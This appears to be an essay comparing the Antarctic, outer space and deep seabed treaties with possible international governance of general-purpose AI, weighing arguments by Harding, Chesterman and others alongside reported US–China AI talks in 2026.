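# Can treaties for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed serve as models for governing general-purpose AI?

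## What the three treaties govern, and how AI differs at first sight

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 are commons treaties, which govern how states may use a place that no state owns or where they have agreed to set aside claims of ownership. All three restrict military activity, protect scientific research and deal with territorial claims. The seabed regime also has a permanent body that awards mining contracts. Some writers on AI governance cite these agreements as precedents for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many civilian and military tasks without having been built for any one of them. The treaties sometimes require less than their reputation suggests, which affects how good they are as precedents.

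### Antarctica

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), the official text published by the United Nations, covers everything south of 60° South, including ice shelves, but does not affect states' existing rights on the high seas there (Article VI).

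Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes only. It prohibits military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons testing, but allows soldiers and military equipment to support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Article II guarantees freedom of scientific investigation, and Article III commits the parties to exchange plans, staff and results as far as is practicable. The 1959 text has no rule on mining, which the parties dealt with only in an environmental protocol of 1991, as Race (2011) recounts in *Policies for Scientific Exploration and Environmental Protection*.

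Seven states had already claimed parts of Antarctica, some of them overlapping, and other states recognised none of these claims. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty freezes the dispute without settling it. A state that joins does not give up its own claim or accept anyone else's. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A Soviet station on ice that Australia claims therefore neither weakens Australia's claim nor supports a Soviet one. The United States and Russia still maintain what the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) calls a "basis of claim", a reserved position that Article IV also protects.

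Article VII lets rivals inspect each other. Certain parties may appoint their own nationals as observers, who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to all of Antarctica, including stations, installations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. The same parties may also survey any area from the air. The host cannot veto a visit and has no right to advance warning of it. Every party must announce its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel it plans to send.

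Only the twelve original signatories and later members that show their interest through substantial research, for example by setting up a station, may appoint observers (Article IX). The same group can adopt new measures only by unanimous agreement. Governments do most of the work in Antarctica through national research programmes, but the duty to give notice also covers expeditions by private citizens.

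### Outer space

Less than ten months after the Antarctic Treaty was signed in Washington, President Dwight D. Eisenhower (1960) proposed extending its principle to space in *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations*. He wanted states to agree not to appropriate celestial bodies, carry on warlike activities there, or put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The UN would verify every launch in advance. The Soviet government refused to restrict space to peaceful uses unless the United States gave up its foreign bases from which missiles could reach Soviet territory. It dropped that condition in 1963, after the Limited Test Ban Treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's history in *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. In June 1966 each side submitted a draft. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered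 all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. The Outer Space Treaty came into force in October 1967.

The Department of State describes some of the Outer Space Treaty's provisions as modelled on the Antarctic Treaty. Race's table comparing the two shows that peaceful use, open science, limits on sovereignty and access for observers all carried over, but the treaties are less alike than such a table can show. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty excludes national appropriation by any means, while the Antarctic Treaty froze existing territorial claims, which survive. No state had yet claimed any part of space, so the Outer Space Treaty had no claims to freeze. In *How the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 Influenced the Outer Space Treaty*, a post for the Law Library of Congress, Guido treats both treaties as barring countries from claiming territory, which is right only for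 space.

The peaceful-use rule is also narrower in space. Article IV bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies exclusively for peaceful purposes, and repeats almost word for word the Antarctic list of forbidden bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres. The peaceful-only rule does not apply in orbit, where military satellites are lawful and the treaty does not ban conventional weapons. Nor does Article IV cover a nuclear missile that crosses space on the way to its target without going into orbit.

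Inspection rights are weaker too. Under Article XII, stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies are open to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. The article gives no right to examine a satellite in orbit or a rocket on its launch pad. A state may ask to watch another state's launch, but the two must agree on the terms (Article X). The final treaty left out the advance UN check that Eisenhower had proposed. The United States backed the 1963 UN resolution from which the orbital ban grew without any provision for verification (checking that the parties comply). American officials estimated that their own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit well enough.

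The space treaty is more permissive than its model in another respect. Article I opens space to exploration and use by all states, and "use" covers commerce as well as science. The drafters foresaw that companies would be involved. Under Article VI, each state is internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether an agency or a private firm carries them out, and must authorise and continuously supervise private activities. Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage its space objects cause to other parties. A company that launches a satellite has no separate standing under the treaty, so other governments take their complaints to its government.

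### The deep seabed

Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention governs the seabed and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction, which the Convention calls the Area. Parts of it hold nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The opening rules, reproduced in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, declare the Area and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" (Article 136). No state may claim sovereignty over any part, and no state, company or person may acquire rights to the minerals except under the Convention's rules (Article 137). All states may use the Area, but only for peaceful purposes (Article 141). Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the article doesn't list forbidden military activities; a separate 1971 treaty deals with nuclear weapons on the sea floor. All parties may carry out scientific research in the Area (Article 143).

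"Common heritage" has a distributive meaning that the older treaties do not share. Jaeckel (2024) explains in *The Area and the Role of the International Seabed Authority* that the aim was to stop a few technologically advanced states from taking all the benefits. Article 140 therefore calls for equitable sharing of the proceeds, which is the job of the International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica. A 1994 agreement revised Part XI and prevails over it where the two conflict. The Authority's annual report (International Seabed Authority, 2026) lists 172 members at the end of March 2026, made up of 171 states, not including the United States, and the European Union.

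Article 153 of the Convention sets out who may mine the deep seabed. The Authority can mine through its own arm, the Enterprise. States, state enterprises and private companies can also apply, but a company needs a member state to sponsor it. The applicant draws up a plan of work, which becomes a contract once the Authority's 36-member Council approves it. The contract gives exclusive rights to a block of seabed for a limited time, which is 15 years for exploration. The sponsoring state must make sure its company obeys the rules, but it is not liable for a breach if it took all necessary and appropriate measures to prevent it (Article 139).

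The Authority has the right to inspect all installations in the Area that serve mining (Article 153(5)), whereas in Antarctica rival states inspect each other. Its regulations bind every member and members cannot opt out, which Jaeckel calls highly unusual for an international organisation. She also points out that the contracts limit this power, because the Authority largely cannot change a contractor's terms without the contractor's consent. The contracts also mostly remain confidential, so member states cannot easily see what the Authority has agreed to.

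The International Seabed Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of January 2026, 19 of them for nodules, according to its *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). It had no contracts for commercial mining, because the rules for that do not exist yet. The Authority's Council again failed to finish those rules in July 2026 and will resume in March 2027, as Mongabay reported in *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). At the same meeting, the Council extended the contract of Nauru Ocean Resources, a Nauru-sponsored subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Another of the firm's subsidiaries has applied for US permits to mine many of the same areas under a 1980 US law, outside the Authority. The firm expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals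 Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

Even the boundaries of these places are not equally clear. Antarctica's is a line of latitude, but the Outer Space Treaty does not define where space begins. The Area starts where national jurisdiction ends, which depends on how far each coastal state's continental shelf extends. By March 2026, only 20 members of the International Seabed Authority had deposited charts or coordinates of their shelf's outer limits with it.

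### How companies make and use a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. At the start of training, the numbers are random. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), measures how far off the predictions were, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can score the attempts.

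All this is arithmetic, and the amount is what makes training a large undertaking. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts training on text at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An H100, a specialised AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in this kind of work. One chip would need more than 2,800 years for the example here, while 16,000 working together need about two months. The chips have to exchange results every few seconds, so developers normally connect them with fast cables in a data centre, a building with the electricity and cooling to keep many computers running. "Compute" is the usual word for this computing power and for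 the chips that supply it. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can need considerably more compute than this example.

Those two months of training produce a file. At two bytes per parameter, the 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, reduces the file to 200 gigabytes with some loss of quality. Anyone who has the file can copy it without repeating the training, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

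Running the model also requires chips, but far fewer per user. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a thousand-token answer needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about two seconds of arithmetic for one H100. But the model file is too big for one chip's memory, so an operator has to spread it over several.

A developer can make the model available in two ways. It can keep the file on computers it controls and serve the model over the internet, with chips in a data centre computing the answers to users' requests. Users never hold the file, and the developer can keep records, refuse requests or close accounts. Or the developer can publish the file as an open-weight model ("weights" is another word for parameters). Anyone can then download it, run it on their own or rented chips, and train it further for their own purposes, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

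General-purpose AI is built and run in data centres on the territory of particular states, not in a commons, and private companies own most of these data centres. A finished model can be in several countries within a day. It is also dual use, meaning that the same model has both civilian and military applications, such as drafting insurance letters and planning an army's supplies.

Some writers argue that the treaties for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed can serve as models for governing general-purpose AI, because the treaties show that rivals can agree on rules early. Critics reply that the treaties govern places that have clear boundaries and few ways in, and where activity is visible, whereas general-purpose AI is software that companies develop and whose military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. Others accept much of that description but argue that AI still depends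 on chips and data centres, which governments can count, monitor and withhold.

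## The case for using the commons treaties as a model

### Harding's argument from the space treaty

In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020) uses the Outer Space Treaty to argue that governments could reach a global agreement on AI, at least on general principles, which many people working on AI doubted at the time. Harding was for many years head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind and has also advised a British deputy prime minister. She points out that governments concluded the treaty in 1967, in the middle of the Cold War and before anyone had walked on the Moon. She thinks the world then was at least as dangerous and complicated as it is today.

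She finds the two technologies alike. Both promised an enormous scientific advance, nobody could say when or how it would come, people worried about what could go wrong, and the leading powers were hostile to one another. She gives political leadership much of the credit for the outcome. President Kennedy's aim of putting a man on the Moon within the decade pushed governments to settle policy for a technology that was still emerging.

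Harding also counts the treaty's brevity in its favour, writing that its limited nature "was a feature and not a flaw". The drafters settled what they could without waiting until they could predict everything, so a framework was in place by the first landing. The negotiating history partly supports her, since the final text omitted the advance check on launches that Eisenhower had wanted, which would probably have made agreement harder.

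A brief treaty can still be specific. Quartz, the business news site, compared the space treaty with the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. One of the OECD principles is that "AI should benefit people and the planet", and almost any government could claim to comply with it. The space treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on celestial bodies, so a government that built a military base on the Moon would plainly break it.

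The bans praised in Quartz apply only to places nobody had yet reached. The 1967 treaty let both superpowers keep the military satellites they already had in orbit. This fits Harding's advice to agree early, but it complicates using the treaty as a model for AI. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, told Quartz that algorithms are already everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s. If AI is more like orbit than the Moon in this respect, an agreement modelled on the 1967 treaty would leave most existing uses alone.

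Harding herself expects that the Outer Space Treaty will not last as a framework for governing space, because it cannot deal with the growing number of private satellite companies, with debris, or with American and British preparations for conflict in orbit. She says the drafters did not foresee that space technology would become so cheap, or that companies would ever be able to explore space. The last claim goes too far, since Article VI expressly covers private activities in space. But the treaty lacks detailed rules for a commercial industry, such as rules on buying and selling assets, and that gap matters for AI because companies do most of the development.

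Harding extended the argument to book length in *AI Needs You* (2024), which draws on the histories of the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. In her summary of the book, *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, she explains that she is more interested in the politics of each case than in technical details such as the superpowers' relative satellite capabilities. This is a weakness, because one such detail, American confidence in tracking launches, helped make the orbital ban acceptable without inspections.

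### Three meanings of "model"

People who call these treaties a model for AI may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that the treaties prove rivals can agree on rules for a new and dangerous field. A more ambitious claim is that governments can copy the treaties' principles, such as peaceful use or the ban on national appropriation. The most ambitious is that governments can copy the treaties' institutions, with their councils, inspectors and courts.

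Harding argues mainly from precedent. She warns that past lessons "cannot be simply superimposed onto the present" but asks readers to take heart from what proved politically possible. Her argument needs only one real agreement between serious rivals, and the Outer Space Treaty was one. This precedent refutes the view that agreement is impossible, but it does not establish how likely agreement is.

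Any estimate of the odds would also have to count the failures. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, mentions two that never came into being: the international Atomic Development Authority that governments discussed at the start of the nuclear age, and earlier schemes for global regulation of military aviation. Harding's other examples do not help much here, because British rules on embryo research and the Clinton administration's arrangements for internet domain names did not depend on a bargain between hostile powers. The Antarctic Treaty, which her essay leaves out, would be a better example.

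### Copying the principles

Harding goes some way towards the second claim. She calls it a revolutionary idea that space belongs to the world and not to any one nation or company, and her book calls for AI that is "peaceful in its intent". Some principles in the three treaties would be easier to transfer to AI than others. A rule that each state must answer for its companies needs only a government with authority over each developer, and AI developers have offices, staff and data centres in particular countries. A peaceful-use rule requires other governments to be able to recognise military use, which is much harder when the same model can do civilian or military work.

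The seabed regime's common heritage principle would demand the most, because it assumes that nobody owns the resource and that an authority controls access to it. To apply the principle to AI, governments would have to decide what humanity owns. If that were the models themselves, states would have to take rights away from the companies that hold them, whereas nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially when Part XI was drafted. A weaker version would share only access or revenue and leave ownership unchanged. *International AI Institutions* lists the distribution of benefits or access as one of seven types of AI institution that scholars and practitioners have suggested. Such an institution could work without any claim that AI belongs to everyone.

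A 2023 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, looks to the law of the sea as a whole, not just its seabed chapter. It recommends the ocean as a better guide for AI than nuclear weapons, because states and private organisations have long had to share the ocean, and because nuclear comparisons encourage people to see AI only as a frightening contest between great powers. The Law of the Sea Convention and related agreements cover the security of ships and ports, pollution and seabed activities, and merchant ships from many countries carry goods worth billions of dollars under those rules. The post argues that old disputes over the freedom of the seas raise questions that also apply to data: how freely it should move, how far governments should control it and what part companies should play.

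This argument has an advantage over Harding's because it centres on private companies. For the same approach to work for AI, each company would need a state willing and able to supervise it. That can go wrong, as it has in shipping. Many merchant ships sail under flags of convenience, meaning that their owners have registered them in a country they have little connection with, often to get lower taxes or lighter rules. An AI company might choose its home country for the same reasons.

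The post acknowledges a much graver failure in Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Britain outlawed the trade in 1807 and its navy seized thousands of slave ships, but it could not police the whole South Atlantic, and British banks went on supporting slavery in Brazil. The post takes this history as a warning that attempts to govern a new domain have unforeseen effects. The history also shows that a clear prohibition and the strongest navy of the time were not enough to stop the trade while it stayed profitable. The post doesn't say which rules of the sea governments should adapt for AI, so it is better read as an argument for a different comparison than as a proposal.

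### Copying the institutions

Paul Nemitz, a lawyer, makes the strongest of the three claims. According to *International AI Institutions*, he takes the institutions of the Law of the Sea Convention as a model for AI, including an international court to enforce the treaty. The Convention set up a standing tribunal in Hamburg, and one of the tribunal's chambers can hear disputes between the Seabed Authority and the companies that hold its contracts. A similar court for AI could hear disputes that governments and AI companies would otherwise have to settle through diplomacy.

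An AI institution modelled on the International Seabed Authority would work only if the states where the leading developers are based joined it. The United States has stayed out of the Authority, and a company that wants to mine the international seabed is now seeking American permits instead. The institution would also need something to grant or refuse, as the Authority has with exclusive rights to blocks of seabed. It would have to act quickly too, because the Authority dates from 1994 and still has no finished rules for commercial mining, and an AI regulator that slow would fall many generations of models behind.

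The Antarctic regime's Committee for Environmental Protection is a more modest model. It gives expert advice to the meetings where the treaty's parties make decisions. *International AI Institutions* suggests looking at it, though AI proposals had not yet drawn on it when the review appeared. A committee that only advises does not need power over companies or the backing of a court, but it does need information. Bak-Coleman and others, whose work the review summarises, warn that restrictions on data often hinder research into the effects of digital technology, and they would probably hinder a committee on AI too.

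Khan also wants an institution, though he does not propose copying one from these treaties. He told Quartz that any first set of rules for AI would contain mistakes or become outdated, so governments should create a body able to revise them. His argument directly challenges Harding's praise of a thin treaty. A short text is easier to agree on, but somebody has to fill the gaps later, and the Outer Space Treaty created no permanent body to do so.

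The commons treaties have only a small place in the wider debate. *International AI Institutions* finds that writers discussing an institution to monitor and enforce limits on AI most often turn to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The review also cautions against analogies with organisations that governments founded decades ago. States now often prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States has moved away from treaties towards agreements that are not legally binding.

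### The US–China talks of 2026

Current events can test the precedent claim most directly, since the United States and China are now the two main rivals in AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported on September 21 that officials from the two countries had discussed AI during trade consultations that month. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described this round of contacts as the countries' first AI dialogue and noted that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

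President Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments published lists of what they had agreed, which nearly match on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two items, but uses the term AI instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, which appears in the American text.

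Neither passage explains what counts as an incident, how soon one side must report it or who will answer the call. Neither limits what a state or company may build or use. The leaders also committed to a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but had not yet concluded it. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs, but quoted a Beijing analyst who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship's stability last longer.

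The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a closer precedent for the incident channel than the commons treaties are. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it to keep encounters between their navies from escalating. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Scharre, Horowitz and others for a similar agreement on autonomous military systems. Such agreements let each side keep its forces and technology and try to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, whereas the Antarctic and space treaties ban certain activities.

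Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that Trump had not given a specific definition of superintelligence. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

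In the same interview, Bessent also described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The broad version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the narrow one might cover only the decision to start the larger attack that includes the drone.

Bessent gave both versions orally, and the written Chinese account does not make clear which one the leaders meant. Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to that account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong (2026) for the website Guangming Online. The account presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention a deal on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that more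 than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told his interviewer that American companies had to keep their lead and that this did not affect the agreement on military use.

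These talks support the modest form of the precedent claim. Two rivals in a technological race agreed in writing to discuss AI's risks and to set up a channel for incidents. They have not yet agreed on anything as definite as the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but more than six years passed between Eisenhower's proposal and the finished text of the space treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

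## The case that rules for a place do not carry over

Critics of the analogy object that rules for a place depend on physical facts that have no counterpart in software. They can still accept that hostile governments sometimes agree on rules early.

This argument holds that commons treaties rely on four properties of the places they govern: each place has a boundary, there are few ways in, activity there is visible, and the operators are few and mostly states. It also holds that general-purpose AI has none of these properties. If both premises are true, governments that copied the treaties would get the rules without the conditions that made them workable.

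### What a place does for a treaty

A geographic boundary saves a treaty's drafters from defining an activity precisely. An inspector who found a military base in Antarctica would not have to judge how dangerous it was. Argentina's naval base at Ushuaia is lawful because it lies north of the Antarctic Treaty's boundary, by about five degrees of latitude. AI has no such boundary, so a treaty would have to specify which models or uses it covered, and governments would have to revise the definition as models changed.

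Governments know where to look when there are few ways into a place. Everything people bring to Antarctica arrives by ship or aircraft, every satellite leaves on a rocket, and seabed miners need a ship overhead. A finished AI model, however, can enter a country over an ordinary internet connection.

Activity in Antarctica is also unusually easy to observe. The Council of Managers of National Antarctic Programs (COMNAP) publishes a map of the main stations, *Antarctic Facilities Information*, with photographs and webcam links for many of them. Governments with good sensors can track launches and objects in orbit. A seabed mining ship is visible too, although its machines work several kilometres down. A large data centre is at least as easy to see as a ship, but an observer outside cannot tell whether its computers are training a model to plan air strikes or to answer customers' emails.

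Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed each have few facilities or activities to monitor. COMNAP's 34 member programmes work on behalf of their governments and carry out almost all the scientific activity in Antarctica. COMNAP (2017) listed 115 Antarctic facilities that were open or temporarily closed in December of that year. Orbital rockets launch from a few dozen sites, and the deep seabed has 31 exploration contracts. A small inspectorate could keep a file on each of these facilities, sites and contracts. AI is harder to track because there are millions of AI chips and nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model.

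| Property | Antarctica | Outer space | Deep seabed | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 60° South | No agreed line between airspace and space | Edge of national jurisdiction, still partly uncharted | None; a treaty must define the models or uses it covers |
| Ways in | Ships and aircraft | Rockets | Ships with special equipment | Internet or portable drive for a finished model; large data centres for training a new one |
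| Visibility | Stations stand in the open | Other states can track launches and orbits | Ships are visible, machines on the seabed are not | Data centres are visible, the purpose of their work is not |
| Operators | Mostly national research programmes | States at first, now many companies too | States, state enterprises and sponsored companies | Mostly companies; anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model |
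| Count | 115 facilities (2017) | A few dozen launch sites | 31 exploration contracts (2026) | Millions of chips, unknown numbers of model copies |
| Territory | Claims frozen | No national territory | No national territory | Inside particular states |

Only Antarctica has all four properties. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted for decades without an agreed boundary, and companies now do much of what happens in orbit. A commons treaty can therefore last without every property on the critics' list. The second premise is also too strong, because training a frontier model requires a large data centre and few companies can afford it. AI most clearly lacks a boundary and any outward sign of what an operator is using it for.

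### Inspecting what lies inside a border

The last row of the table supports a separate objection, about inspections. An American observer who visits a Russian station in Antarctica enters a building that Russia runs, but the United States does not accept that the ground belongs to anyone. Under the treaty the visit cannot affect any territorial claim, so Russia gives up some privacy but no territory. An inspector at a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would be in a country whose government decides who may enter, and on the premises of a company with rights under that country's law. An AI treaty would therefore need each state's consent, and most states would need a domestic law to make the company admit inspectors.

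Governments have already accepted international inspections of private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in 1993. The American law that implements the convention requires a warrant if the owner refuses entry, and lets the president turn down an inspection that may threaten national security. Sovereignty makes inspection harder without ruling it out. But a president might want to keep foreign inspectors out of a data centre that serves both the public and the armed forces.

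Governments also have enforcement powers within their borders that they lack in a commons. A state can license a data centre on its soil, cut off its electricity or prosecute its managers, whereas no police force operates in orbit. A government should find it easier to enforce an AI rule against its own companies than a rule about the Moon. But a treaty between rivals depends on each government being able to check on the other's companies, which is harder.

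States with no AI industry also lack the kind of legal position that the commons treaties give them. Every state may use outer space, and the seabed regime promises each a share of the proceeds, but a country with no data centres has no comparable claim over the AI models its citizens use. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that all seven G7 members were party to every one of the most prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred states were party to none.

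Commons and territory still differ only in degree. Galloway (1998) observed in *Limits to Sovereignty* that the law restricts sovereignty in the oceans, Antarctica and space, but that states continue their commercial and military activities there. States kept legal authority over their own stations, ships and satellites, so the drafters of the commons treaties also had to work around sovereign governments.

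### Chesterman on companies that outgrow their regulators

Simon Chesterman (2026) sees corporate power as the main obstacle in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of three books including Harding's *AI Needs You*. He is a law professor at the National University of Singapore and was principal researcher for the same UN advisory body when it drafted its report. He thinks the division between public and private power may matter more for AI governance than the ones people usually discuss, between America and China or between rich and poor countries.

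Much of Chesterman's evidence concerns research. The techniques behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government allocated 1.5 billion dollars to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70% of people with new doctorates in AI now go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. Chesterman compares the companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. He grants that today's firms have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

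In his view, the people who want limits on AI therefore cannot impose them. Users have an interest in restraint but almost no leverage over the companies, which could impose limits but have no interest in any that would cost them profits. Governments outside the European Union have mostly avoided new laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad.

Chesterman argues that international organisations such as the UN are often ill-suited to the direct participation of companies and often vehemently opposed to it. When the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI in March 2024, it called on states not to use systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but only encouraged the private sector to obey existing laws. The UN secretary-general had backed the idea of an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the Global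 Digital Compact, which member states adopted later in 2024, did not mention one. It instead asked him to propose a coordinating office that would draw on existing resources.

Another book in the review, by the historian Waqar Zaidi, describes the failed campaigns for international control of aviation and atomic energy between 1920 and 1950. Some campaigners wanted an international air force to keep the peace, but both campaigns led only to more modest oversight. The UN Charter still provides for states to make forces available to the Security Council by special agreement, but no state has ever signed one.

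Chesterman is also unconvinced by Harding's choice of space. She calls AI a blank sheet for global norms, as space once was, and he replies that neither was ever blank. He finds space a curious example for someone who wants the public to shape technology, since private interests now drive exploration and Elon Musk dominates the American programme. He suggests the limits on weapons of mass destruction as a better example of control, because those weapons have largely stayed unused and in the hands of states. Yet he doesn't think the nuclear model would transfer to AI either. Nuclear energy uses specific materials that are unevenly distributed, and atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while he expects weaponised AI to be neither expensive nor difficult to hide. And when Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, everyone in his audience knew about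 Hiroshima, whereas AI has produced no comparable demonstration of harm.

Chesterman's remedies are mostly domestic. Users could organise, as privacy campaigners have, and companies could disclose how much electricity and water their systems use. Governments could break up firms that are too big to regulate, though he thinks only China has done this successfully, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that cut share values by trillions of dollars. Governments could also nationalise such firms, as Britain did with the East India Company in 1858, when it took over the company's territories and armies after the Indian Rebellion. Chesterman sees no willingness to confront companies this way now, and fears that effective global institutions will be created only after a first AI emergency.

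The essay shows that companies do most of the work on AI, but not that states cannot control them. Its own examples from China and Victorian Britain suggest that a determined government can. The UN resolution is also weak evidence about what a treaty could achieve, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states either. The space and seabed treaties already reach companies, through their governments or through contracts. The point about political will is harder to answer, because governments that fear falling behind will hesitate to restrain their own companies. That fear would be just as strong if AI development were confined to one place.

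### Controls for a narrow technology

Another objection is that AI has no input that governments can restrict the way they restrict nuclear material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A few states control the supply of plutonium and enriched uranium, selling to countries that want power stations and refusing those that want bombs. This works only while nobody can get the material elsewhere. According to the commentary, advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but governments probably cannot withhold them for long.

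Another difference is that strict nuclear controls inconvenience relatively few people, because nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and weapons are by far the technology's most important geopolitical use. But general-purpose AI has uses in almost every industry, so a limit on the most capable models would affect hospitals, banks and software firms as well as armies. Each would have a reason to lobby against the limit or look for a substitute.

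It is also hard to say where a limit on AI should fall. AI Frontiers points out that even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to draw the line between having none and having one. But the value of AI rises with its performance, so any cut-off would separate two models that are nearly equally useful. The commentary allows that superintelligence might change this if it gave its creator a lasting lead.

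The commons treaties largely avoided these difficulties because a rule about a place need not single out a technology. The ban on military bases in Antarctica applies whatever equipment the soldiers bring. An AI agreement can't be defined by a place, so it has to cover a technology or a use, which is difficult because AI is so broad. The commentary nevertheless names the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea among its preferred models, alongside the bodies that coordinate civil aviation and telecommunications. It opposes rules that try to keep a technology scarce but accepts rules that coordinate how everyone uses a widely available one.

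*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report by Vermeer (2024) for the American research organisation RAND, describes how the US government used export controls to try to stop the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The controls failed to contain either the algorithms or the programs, and constitutional protection of free speech put their legal basis in doubt. They also set national security against the interests of American business. Vermeer warns policymakers against any mechanism that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

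### When a difference matters

A difference between AI and a place governed by treaty counts against the analogy only if a critic can show that AI lacks some property of the place and that the treaty would have done worse without it. Even then, a defender can reply that something else could do the same job for AI.

The test also applies to new obstacles. Companies earn large sums from AI, while nobody was making money on the Moon in 1967. A critic can say that AI lacks an advantage the Moon had, low commercial stakes, but then has to show that low stakes made the Outer Space Treaty possible.

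The early law of outer space is a useful example because its makers also worked by analogy. *The use of analogies in developing outer space law* (Peterson, 1997) examines how existing ideas influenced governments after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Peterson argues that the influence of such ideas is particularly visible when governments enter a new area or try a new form of cooperation. *Treating Outer Space Like a Place* (Mendenhall, 2018) lists airspace, the seabed and the high seas among the domains to which outer space was compared.

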